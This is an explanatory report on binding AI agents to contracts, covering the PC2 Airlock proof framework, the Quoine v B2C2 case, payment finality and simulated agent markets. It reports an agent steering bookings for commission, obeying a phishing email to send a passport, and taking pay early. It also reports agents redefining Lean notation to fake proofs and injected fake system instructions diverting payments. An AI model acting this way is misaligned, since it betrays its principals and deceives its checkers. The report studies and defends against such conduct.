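*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to block a breach before it happens, whereas collateral and insurance pay the client back after an agent has kept the money. In its framework, PC2, the agent works inside a program called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through it. To make a payment, send a document or book a room, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the terms both sides signed. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

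### A proof with every action

The parties write their contract in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and a set of tools the agent may use. Each tool comes with a model of everything that might happen while it runs. For a hotel booking, this includes a refusal, a lost connection, and a charge that arrives before the confirmation.

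When the agent requests an action, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. Write *C*(*s*) if the clauses hold in state *s*, and *D*(*s*, *s*′) if the tool's model allows state *s*′ at any point during an action that starts from *s*. For every state *s* that satisfies *C* and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

*D*(*s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and *C*(*s*′) holds for every such *s*′

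The first part requires the model to allow at least one outcome for the action. Without it, an action with no outcomes would pass, because it would be trivially true that all its outcomes were safe. The second part rules out any action that could break a clause, even briefly.

Some of these proofs are simple. If an agent has committed €900 of a €2,000 budget and wants a room for at most €500, the budget part of the proof is that 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000. Other proofs may take a long search to find, but the Airlock only has to check each step of the finished proof. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do.

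*Eureka* (2026) gives an idea of the difference in effort. It describes AI agents that search for proofs in Lean, the language PC2 also uses. In 2,044 successful single-agent runs, calls to the AI model took 85.8% of the time and calls to Lean's checking tools took 8.8%. The Lean calls included tests of unfinished proofs, so checking only the final proof should take an even smaller share.

Conditions can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs its own control routine at regular intervals. The routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent's proof must stay valid for a stated number of these intervals. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is €100, the jobs cost €10 an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour. If the Airlock checks every 15 minutes, it must stop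 the jobs once the bill passes €92.50, because waiting for the next check could add €2.50 and stopping could add €5.

### The family's trip

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which works inside the Airlock under these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most €2,000 in bookings, including fees |
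| Passport | Sent only to the consulate |
| Hotels | A recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Agency's pay | €300, held in escrow separately from the budget |
| Goal | Rooms confirmed for all three nights and the visa granted |
| Time limit | 30 days from signing |
| Visa refused or time runs out | The €300 goes back to the family |

No formula can define a good hotel, so both sides agree in advance on an "expert" to judge that one question. Here the expert is an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews.

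The paper then follows a badly behaved agent:

1. It tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5.
2. It finds Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, and books the first night for €900 with a valid proof.
3. An email that claims to come from the visa office tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to obey, and the Airlock rejects the message because the recipient is not the consulate.
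4. It tries to collect its pay early. The Airlock refuses because the visa is still pending.
5. Once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights are booked, the agent proves that it has reached the goal. The Airlock pays the agency €300.

The family doesn't approve that last payment and can't block it, whereas a client who controls the evaluator under ERC-8183 can reject good work and take a refund. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the agency was biased or that the email was malicious, because both actions fail for breaking a clause. The agent also can't leak the passport in another message, because it never sees the contents.

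If the consulate refuses the visa after the agency has done its work, the escrow goes back to the family and the agency goes unpaid. If consulates refuse one such application in five, a €300 fee brings in only €240 on average, and the agency would have to charge €375 to average €300. The family could also owe up to €2,000 for rooms it can't use, because no clause requires free cancellation. The two sides could share the risk differently, for instance by releasing €200 when the rooms are booked and €100 when the visa arrives.

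The Airlock also can't force an agent to act. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks no clause, and the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. PC2 can prevent a forbidden act, but if the agent fails to perform, the Airlock can only end the contract and return the money. A deposit from the agency would give it a reason to start. Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits as a possible addition but leave their design to others.

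### Permission lists and smart contracts

Many safeguards for AI agents use fixed rules to decide which actions are allowed. A rule for the family's trip might cap each night at €600, which keeps three nights within the budget. But it would reject a first night at €900 followed by two at €500, although these cost only €1,900 in total. Under PC2 the agent may choose either plan. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule could allow an action that their proof requirement forbids, given the same tool models and information.

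For the travel budget, this advantage is small. A program that adds up the spending before each booking could enforce the €2,000 limit exactly, without proofs. PC2 offers more when the clauses are so complex that no program can decide in every case whether an action is safe. Any fixed rule must then refuse some safe actions, but the Airlock can still check a proof that a particular action is safe, if the agent finds one in time.

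A smart contract could hold the €300 as tokens on a blockchain, but it couldn't stop an agent from emailing a passport. PC2's Airlock can, because it holds both the passport and the agent's only means of sending it. A smart contract's advantage is that it runs on many computers, so no single host can switch it off.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove the following for any agent, including a malicious one, provided their assumptions hold:

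- Every clause holds at every moment from the start of the contract to its end.
- The contract ends in at most one of three ways. It never started, the agent proved the goal and the Airlock ran the agreed settlement, or the Airlock terminated it on the agreed conditions.
- The protection applies to the real world as well as to the Airlock's records.
- If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock will have begun to settle or terminate it by then.

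The first result follows because the contract can start only in a state where the clauses hold, and each action or control step that begins in such a state keeps them true throughout. Therefore, no step can be the first to break a clause.

The researchers have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, which has checked the reasoning from assumptions to conclusions. It can't check whether the assumptions are true of a real hotel or bank. Before signing, the parties are supposed to record who answers for each one. A typical division for the family's trip would be:

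| Assumption | How it could fail | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that Belvedere is rated 7 | The checker's developers |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | A booking fee missing from the model takes spending over €2,000 | Whoever supplies the tool |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room still listed as confirmed | The tool's supplier, the hotel and the payment company |
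| The Airlock runs as designed | It checks one action and carries out another | The Airlock's developer and host |
| The agent has no other way to act | The agent has its own copy of the card details | The Airlock's host |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The rooms are in three different cities | The family and the agency |

None of these assumptions concerns the agent, so the parties can assess them once and then use the same setup with any agent.

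**Tools and records.** The Airlock records the highest possible charge before it sends a payment order, because the money could leave the account before a receipt arrives. If the card company lets a hotel charge 5% above an agreed limit of €900, the Airlock has to record €945. The guarantee then holds only if the card company never allows a higher charge. A hotel confirmation is harder to rely on. The Airlock can verify that it came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else. On these points, the family has to trust the hotel and the card company instead of the agency.

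A bug in the **checker** could undo every clause at once, because anyone who can prove one false statement can use it to prove anything. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes such a bug in Lean. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof. So did a week-old version of an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had since fixed. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the cause.

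By October, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean came with four additional checkers and a command to run them all. One of the four has a machine-checked proof that its rules never lead to a contradiction. An Airlock that required all of them to agree would be much harder to fool, though the software used to build and run them could still have bugs.

An agent could also change what its proof appears to prove, without tampering with the checker. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that redefined notation in a Lean submission system so that a trivial statement looked like the one they had to prove. The Airlock guards against this by writing the statement itself, using the contract's definitions.

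The travel contract's goal requires a granted visa and a confirmed hotel room for each night, but it doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city. The researchers suggest that AI "formalizers" could draft clauses and then show the parties strange results that would satisfy them, such as hotels in different cities. Reviewed templates for common deals would also help. However, AI translation into formal language is still unreliable. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how well AI translates plain-language statements into Lean. With search and feedback from Lean, 58–65% of the translations passed a check that included their meaning, compared with 20–33% for single attempts.

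The expert adds another weak point. A hotel could write its description to get a higher score from the rating model, and the Airlock would accept the resulting 8 just as it would accept an accurate 8.

### No practical trial yet

Ciliberto and colleagues did not evaluate PC2 in practice, and nobody else appears to have published a test of it by early December 2026. They suggest measuring whether contracts match what the parties meant, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and how many resources the whole process uses. They also want any trial to count the useful work that agents finish, because an Airlock could prevent every breach by rejecting every request.

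Recent work on software suggests that proofs may be easier to find than they once were. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. Similar methods could verify the Airlock's own tools. But those proofs concern fixed software, whereas a travel agent needs a new proof for each booking, before prices and availability change. The Signal proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's behaviour, which must be correct for the proofs to mean anything.

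The paper covers one agent under one contract. The researchers plan a second paper on agents that share resources and on subcontracts. Until then, if a travel agent hires another agent to handle the visa, PC2 has no worked-out method for binding that second agent to the family's clauses.

### Remote attestation

The agency could host the Airlock itself, but the family would then need to know that the agency hadn't altered it. Remote attestation lets the family check which program is running on the agency's machine. It uses a protected area of the processor, the same kind of hardware that A402 relies on. *AI Identity* (2026) says this hardware protects a program even from the machine's owner.

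The check has three steps:

1. The family's agent sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs a report containing the hash and the number.
3. The family's agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published Airlock code.

The family could check the agency's agent in the same way, but it would learn little. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, attestation can show which program is running, but if the code is secret, it can't show that the program is trustworthy. PC2 avoids this problem by having the parties attest the Airlock instead, whose code is open, so the agency can keep its agent private.

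Attestation requires trusting other companies. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the signature traces back to a key belonging to the platform's provider, such as Intel or Amazon. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the protected hardware, the vendor's attestation system and the list of approved hashes. If that list is out of date, the family could accept an Airlock with a known bug. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign false evidence for a fake Airlock.

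Attestation also can't keep the machine switched on. If the agency unplugs it, the Airlock can't return the €300 on day 30. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the escrow with a payment service that refunds it automatically unless the Airlock renews the hold.

### Agents that read each other's code

Tennenholtz's 2004 result offers a different way for programs to bind themselves. In a program equilibrium, as he defined it, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. For the dataset sale, each player could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, perform my side of the deal. Otherwise, do nothing."

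If both agents submit it, the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 50. If the seller instead submits a program that takes the money and keeps the file, the two programs don't match, so the buyer doesn't pay and the seller gets nothing. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to McAfee's 1984 work, well before Tennenholtz named the idea.

The program is fragile because one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate the other player instead. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other player does in the simulation. The simulated player may also run a simulation, but the chain eventually ends. If each program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, the chain involves 20 programs on average. With three players, each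 simulation would start 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations would keep growing.

Letting agents read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that if two fixed actions form an equilibrium, so do two programs that always choose them. Two agents that never perform are therefore also stable. Many lopsided deals are stable too, because almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) reports that Kalai and colleagues proved a similar result in 2010 for commitment devices in general.

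Program equilibrium also assumes that the program each side reads is the one that will act. Attestation could provide evidence of that, but both agents would have to reveal their code. Two agents built on the same language model would seldom match exactly, because their principals give them different instructions. PC2 doesn't need the agents to match or to reveal anything. It also doesn't need them to respond sensibly to incentives, because the Airlock blocks a forbidden action even if the agent would lose by taking it.

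### Threats and cartels

A device that makes promises believable can do the same for threats and illegal agreements. Suppose two agents sell cleaned datasets that cost 60 each to produce, and two buyers would each pay up to 150. The sellers agree to charge 140 and take one buyer each, so each earns 80. Either could earn 158 by secretly charging 139 and winning both buyers. This temptation helps break up cartels. But if both agents can sell only through an Airlock whose clauses forbid any price below 140, neither can prove that a sale at 139 is allowed.

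To make this work, the sellers would have to give the Airlock control of something every sale requires, such as the only copy of the data. Signatures alone would not stop either principal from selling the same data through a second agent outside the Airlock.

Threats are easier to arrange. In a sale with two-sided deposits, a buyer that demands an extra 40 to accept the file has to convince the seller that it isn't bluffing. The buyer's principal could bind its agent with a clause that forbids accepting the file until the 40 arrives, and use attestation to show the seller that the clause is in force. The seller might protect itself by signing a clause that forbids paying extra. But if each side signed its clause without knowing about the other's, both would lose their deposits, so each has a reason to commit first.

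Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that binding commitments can support harmful coordination and threats. They suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts and limiting the resources and operations an Airlock provides. They don't say which contracts should need approval or who should give it, and they leave the protection of outsiders to institutions beyond PC2.

A cartel could easily avoid needing approval from an Airlock's host, because anyone can host one. It could run its own Airlock or find a host that approves contracts without checking them. Banks and payment companies are better placed to impose limits, since most contracts need them to move money. They could refuse to serve an Airlock unless its operator disclosed the contract. A regulator who saw a clause against selling below 140 would have clear evidence of price-fixing. Disclosure matters more for cartels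 than for threats. A threat works only if the victim knows about it, so the victim can report it, but a cartel has good reason to hide its contract from the buyers who pay the higher price.

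## Quoine v B2C2: who is bound when programs trade

An agent can agree to a ruinous price and still keep its contract. Two programs did this in Singapore in April 2017, when they traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the firm that had profited sued. The Singapore International Commercial Court tried the case in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal decided the appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The judges had to decide whether a deal that no person saw was binding, and whether the exchange could undo it after settlement.

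### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran the exchange and was its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert for such faults was switched off.

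Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders. One of them was B2C2, a British firm whose program set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate was about 0.04. Late on 19 April, the following happened without any human involvement:

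1. Quoine's platform calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral.
2. To repay their loans, it ordered ether for them at the best available price.
3. The best available price rose until it reached B2C2's fallback. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.
4. The platform updated all the accounts at once. It sold about 3,000 bitcoin for one customer, Pulsar, that had only 13.5, because it had no check on whether customers could pay.

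At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the account entries. By then, B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin through nine exchanges.

### Contract, mistake and trust

| Question | Trial, 2019 | Appeal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Quoine break its contract by cancelling the trades? | Yes | Yes |
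| Did a mistake make the trades invalid? | No | No, by four judges to one |
| Did Quoine hold the bitcoin on trust for B2C2? | Yes | No |

Quoine's terms told users that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine argued that this bound only the users, but the judges found nothing in the wording to exempt the exchange. Quoine also relied on a risk statement that it had put on its website four weeks before the trades. The statement warned that Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that this warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users that their terms had changed. The appeal judges added that the warning would not have helped Quoine even if it had been, because it covered prices that the system had got wrong, and both programs had traded as their designers intended.

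The trust claim concerned what B2C2 owned once the trades had settled. If Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, Quoine's creditors generally couldn't take it in a bankruptcy. The trial judge inferred a trust because Quoine kept customers' assets apart from its own. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed. Quoine recorded balances in a database that did not have to match the coins in storage, and it had warned customers that they might lose their assets if it failed. B2C2's balance was therefore more like a bank deposit, a debt that Quoine owed. An agent that leaves coins on an exchange after a trade settles could likewise lose them if the exchange fails before the agent withdraws them.

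The trial judge left B2C2 with a claim for damages because bitcoin's price had risen so much by 2019 that the judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine hand over the coins. When the appeal judgment came, almost three years after the trades, the courts had still not decided how much Quoine owed.

### What the programmer knew

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible part of the law aimed at fairness, if the other side only had reason to know of the mistake but also behaved unconscionably.

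The majority held that Quoine's customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of the deal, not about one of its terms. The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case that holding was wrong.

Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. B2C2's program could only follow rules that Boonen had written, so the judges looked at his state of mind. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trade would also count.

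Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual conditions. He knew nothing about Quoine's fault until after the trades, and his email the next morning came too late to count.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

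Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening. He thought such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once, as Boonen did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades because nobody had suggested that doing so would harm B2C2 or an innocent third party.

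Under the majority's rule, traders can expect that a deal will usually stand, but the rule favors a programmer who doesn't think much about rare events. Boonen won partly because he had never considered in detail how anyone might come to accept his fallback price. Mance's rule gives a more sensible result when the price is wrong by a factor of 250. It would be harder to apply if the price were only 50% too high, since a reasonable trader might see either an error or a bad bargain.

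### When nobody wrote the price

The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". A language model that negotiates has no equivalent of Boonen's fallback price. Suppose that in the dataset sale, the buyer's agent offers 10,000 instead of 100 and the seller's agent accepts. The seller's side includes several people who might count as the programmer:

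- The model's developer trained it on a huge amount of text and has never heard of this sale.
- The company that built the agent gave it general instructions about negotiating.
- The seller told it to get a good price.

None of them knew about the offer or planned to exploit such an error, so under the majority's test the buyer would probably owe 10,000. The result would be different if the seller had told its agent to accept any offer that looked like a typing error.

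The agent might also have written in its log that the buyer had probably added two zeros by accident. A court could treat this as the seller's own knowledge, but the Singapore judges looked at what a person knew. If courts relied on logs, sellers would also have a reason to use agents that don't keep any.

Making the model deterministic would not solve the problem. An operator can set a language model to always choose the most likely next word, which makes its answers much more repeatable, but nobody has decided what those answers will be. Mance's test is easier to apply to such a model because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer, and a reasonable seller would know that 10,000 was a mistake.

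### Who is bound by an agent's agreement

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with it describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, it attributes each action to whoever used the system to perform it, even if the result surprised that person.

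A business that rents an agent from a software company would therefore usually be bound by the agent's deals. It might have a separate claim against the software company, which the Model Law leaves to other rules.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule that a user's state of mind could show in how the system was designed and put into operation, much like the approach in Singapore. It decided to leave this to judges. Instead, it offers countries an optional rule on unexpected actions, Article 8, which protects the user of a system if two conditions hold:

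- The user could not reasonably have expected what the system did.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

In the dataset sale, this would probably free the buyer from the offer of 10,000. It could also help the buyer if hidden text on a web page had hijacked its agent, because the article covers interference by outsiders. But if the hijacked agent made an ordinary offer of 100, the seller would have no reason to suspect anything, so the buyer would still be bound.

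Article 8 might not have helped Quoine. It applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have pointed to the term that made filled orders irreversible. The article also doesn't specify when the other side must have known, which matters because B2C2 didn't suspect during the night that anything was wrong, but did by morning.

The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for businesses that want to settle these questions in their own contracts, though the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May draft.

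American law has recognised such contracts for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The definition of an electronic agent covers any program that acts without a person's review, so it can include an agent built on a language model.

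Section 10 of UETA gives people a limited right to undo mistakes. Suppose a person ordering computing time from a company's program types 100 hours instead of 10, and the program offers no chance to correct the order. The person can cancel by notifying the company promptly and returning what they received, as long as they haven't used it or benefited from it. The company can't remove this right in its terms.

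The right covers an error "made by the individual", which fits a typing mistake but not easily a mistake by the person's own AI agent. It doesn't apply when two companies' agents deal with each other. A seller can also avoid it by adding a confirmation step, which an agent might complete in a fraction of a second without noticing the error.

Another part of section 10 is more useful to agents. If two sides agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that side can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Two agents could agree to repeat back the price and quantity before each deal. If an order for 10 hours then arrived as 100 and only the seller's agent skipped the check, the buyer would not have to pay for 100. If neither part of section 10 applies, the ordinary law of mistake does, and an American court would face much the same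 questions as the judges in Singapore.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case concerned misleading information on a website, so it doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent negotiates a bad deal.

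### Finality and reversal

If an exchange can reverse a trade, everyone who has relied on that trade is at risk. The risk is most dangerous when a bank fails. Some European countries once had a "zero-hour" rule, under which a bankruptcy took effect from the midnight before the court's order. Suppose bank A pays bank B €100 million at 10 am, B uses the money to pay bank C, and a court declares A bankrupt at 3 pm. A's liquidator could then demand the €100 million back from B, which no longer has it. If the banks had netted their payments, removing A's payments would change what all the others owed.

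The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects payment and securities systems that member states have designated. A payment order that enters such a system before a participant's insolvency begins remains binding, and the insolvency cannot retroactively undo earlier transfers. Each system's rules also set when an order becomes irrevocable.

The directive protects the transfer, but the payer can still sue over the deal behind it. Someone who sent money because of fraud or a technical error can seek repayment, as long as this doesn't unwind the system's netting or revoke the original order. If the claim succeeds, the recipient makes a new payment back to the payer, and everyone else's transfers stand. Quoine could have left the trades in place while it or its customers pursued such a claim, but on the majority's reasoning, a claim against B2C2 would have failed.

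Card payments are much easier to reverse. If goods don't arrive or don't match their description, the buyer's bank can take the money back through a chargeback, often up to 120 days later. This protects buyers who pay strangers first, but it leaves sellers unsure whether they can keep the money. In the dataset sale, a dishonest buyer could download the file, dispute the payment and keep a copy. Handling a dispute also costs far more than the one-cent payments that many agents make.

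A blockchain transfer becomes harder to reverse as more blocks follow it. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power would have about a 0.02% chance of overturning a payment after six blocks, or roughly an hour. The people who run a blockchain can still agree to change its records. Most Ethereum users did this in 2016 to recover about 3.6 million ether after an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund's code. Those who objected kept the old ledger, which still runs with its own currency.

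Courts can order people to return coins, even though they can't rewrite a blockchain. The Singapore Court of Appeal cites a 2018 Canadian case in which a company, Copytrack, accidentally sent an investor ether worth about C$400,000 instead of its own, much cheaper tokens. The Canadian court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover the ether even though the investor had passed it on. Such a claim is useful only if someone can identify the current holder, so if an agent pays an anonymous wallet by mistake, its operator may have nobody to sue.

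### Proof of permission and proof of performance

If an agent's deal ends in a dispute, the parties need evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the buyer could sign a digital record, called a mandate, allowing its agent to spend up to 120 on a cleaned dataset before Friday. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also creates a signed record of what a customer authorised. According to a comparison published by the Legal Context Protocol, these systems cover authorisation, spending limits and the scope of an agent's powers, among other things, but not the merchant's terms or the handling of disputes.

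A mandate could have prevented the argument over the offer of 10,000. If the seller's agent has to check the mandate before accepting, it will see the limit of 120 and know that the buyer never approved such a price. The buyer could then use this as evidence under Article 8. A mandate helps less when the agent makes a bad deal within its limits. If the dataset is worth only 20 and the agent pays 120, the record shows that the buyer allowed that price.

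The Legal Context Protocol records which terms applied to a deal. Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, which provides arbitration services, launched it in June 2026. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works:

1. Before paying, the agent downloads the terms and checks that their hash matches the one quoted for the deal.
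2. If it accepts them, the payment record includes the hash.
3. Both sides keep a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy and show that it matches the record.

A record like this would have left Quoine and B2C2 with less to argue about. If the hash had covered the risk statement, Quoine could have shown that B2C2's program had received it before trading. Otherwise, B2C2 could have shown that the statement was not among the agreed terms. The judges would still have had to decide what the statement meant.

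The Legal Context Protocol also has a simpler level, *Level 1*, that doesn't use hashes. Under it, an agent that finds a service's published terms and goes ahead with the transaction counts as accepting them. A court might not always agree, and without a hash it may be hard to prove which version of the terms the agent saw.

Each record answers a different question about the dataset sale:

| Question | Evidence |
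|---|---|
| Did the buyer allow its agent to spend 100? | The signed mandate |
| Which terms did the agents accept? | The hash of the terms and a saved copy |
| Did the buyer pay? | The payment record |
| Did the seller deliver properly cleaned data? | None of these records |

The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the Legal Context Protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. A seller could present a valid mandate, matching terms and proof of payment for a file full of random numbers. The protocol's *Level 4* allows optional links to escrow and to services that compare what a seller promised with what it delivered, but someone still has to judge the file.

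### Time to cancel

The two sides could instead agree on a cancellation window, a period in which either can withdraw before the deal becomes final. European consumers who buy online usually have 14 days to change their minds, though they can lose this right for a download once it begins with their consent. Businesses have no such general right and would have to write one into the contract.

A cancellation window long enough for a person is very long for an agent. B2C2's program resold almost a third of its bitcoin in less than a day. If its buyers had also resold the coins, cancelling the first trade would have forced someone further down the chain to replace coins or claim a loss. To prevent this, every buyer would have to hold what it bought until the window closed, which would remove much of the benefit of trading quickly.

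People would also struggle to check every deal an agent makes. An agent that makes 1,000 deals an hour makes 24,000 in a day. Someone who spends two minutes on each can check 240 in an eight-hour shift, or 1%. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) questions whether human oversight of agents works well even when there is time for it, because people often accept complex terms without reading them carefully.

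A right to cancel for any reason also has a price, because it is the same kind of free option that one side gets in an atomic swap. If the asset's price typically moves by 5% a day, the formula used there gives these values for a deal worth 100:

| Window | Value of the right to cancel | Who could use it to catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.007 | Software |
| 10 minutes | 0.17 | Software, or a person who is already watching |
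| 1 day | 2.00 | A person, for a small number of deals |
| 14 days | 7.50 | A person, for a small number of deals |

As in a swap, a seller would have to charge for the longer windows.

Limiting cancellation to obvious errors removes most of the option's value, but the parties need to define an error beforehand. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price. They chose that threshold after the crash, so traders couldn't have known which trades would stand. Someone who had bought a share at a very low price and resold it at a normal one could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the share. The exchanges afterwards adopted fixed thresholds.

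It would be better for agents to stop most errors before settlement. Quoine's platform could have rejected any order more than 50% away from the last normal price, and it could have checked that Pulsar had 3,000 bitcoin before selling them. Either check would take a fraction of a second. For large deals, the agents could hold the money in escrow for ten minutes while software looks for errors that the parties have defined in advance.

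## Test markets: whether AI negotiators keep what they agree

Quoine's market maker failed because someone forgot to update its passwords, and B2C2's program did what its designer had written. Agents built on language models are harder to predict. Since 2025, researchers have let them trade and make promises in experiments to see what goes wrong. A deal between two such agents can fail in three ways:

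- **An agent will not perform.** The dataset seller takes the 100 and never sends the file.
- **An agent cannot perform.** The buyer's agent agrees to pay 110 when its principal has only 100.
- **An agent agreed to something its principal never wanted.** The buyer's agent orders a dataset that its principal already owns.

Collateral can discourage the seller from keeping the file. But it won't add another 10 to the buyer's account, and it would hold the buyer to buying a useless dataset.

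### Payments to the wrong business

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. If the order lacked any required dish or amenity, it was worth nothing to the customer, who still paid for it.

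The researchers then let a business put false claims in its description, such as fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about its rivals. In other runs, the description contained text disguised as a system instruction to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to both kinds of manipulation. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulating business when its description contained the fake instructions.

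Neither side breaks its word in such a sale. The agent pays, and the business may serve exactly the meal it offered. Escrow would not help the customer if the evaluator compared the meal with the order, because the order was wrong. The evaluator would have to know what the customer asked the agent for.

Agents also made poor choices without any manipulation. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model chose the first offer it received 60–100% of the time. If buyers' agents behave like this in a real market, the buyer may never see a second offer, so a seller gains little by pledging a larger deposit than its rivals.

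The simulation stopped at payment. No restaurant had to cook anything, so the results say nothing about whether sellers' agents deliver.

### Agreeing to an impossible price

A buyer's agent can also promise money that its principal doesn't have. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers told buyers never to exceed their budget and sellers never to go below cost.

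Each pair bargained over each product at five budgets. For a product with a retail price of 100 and a wholesale cost of 80, the budgets would be 120, 100, 90, 80 and 64. At the lowest budget, no price suits both sides, so the agents should walk away. A deal at 70, for example, would be above the buyer's budget and below the seller's cost.

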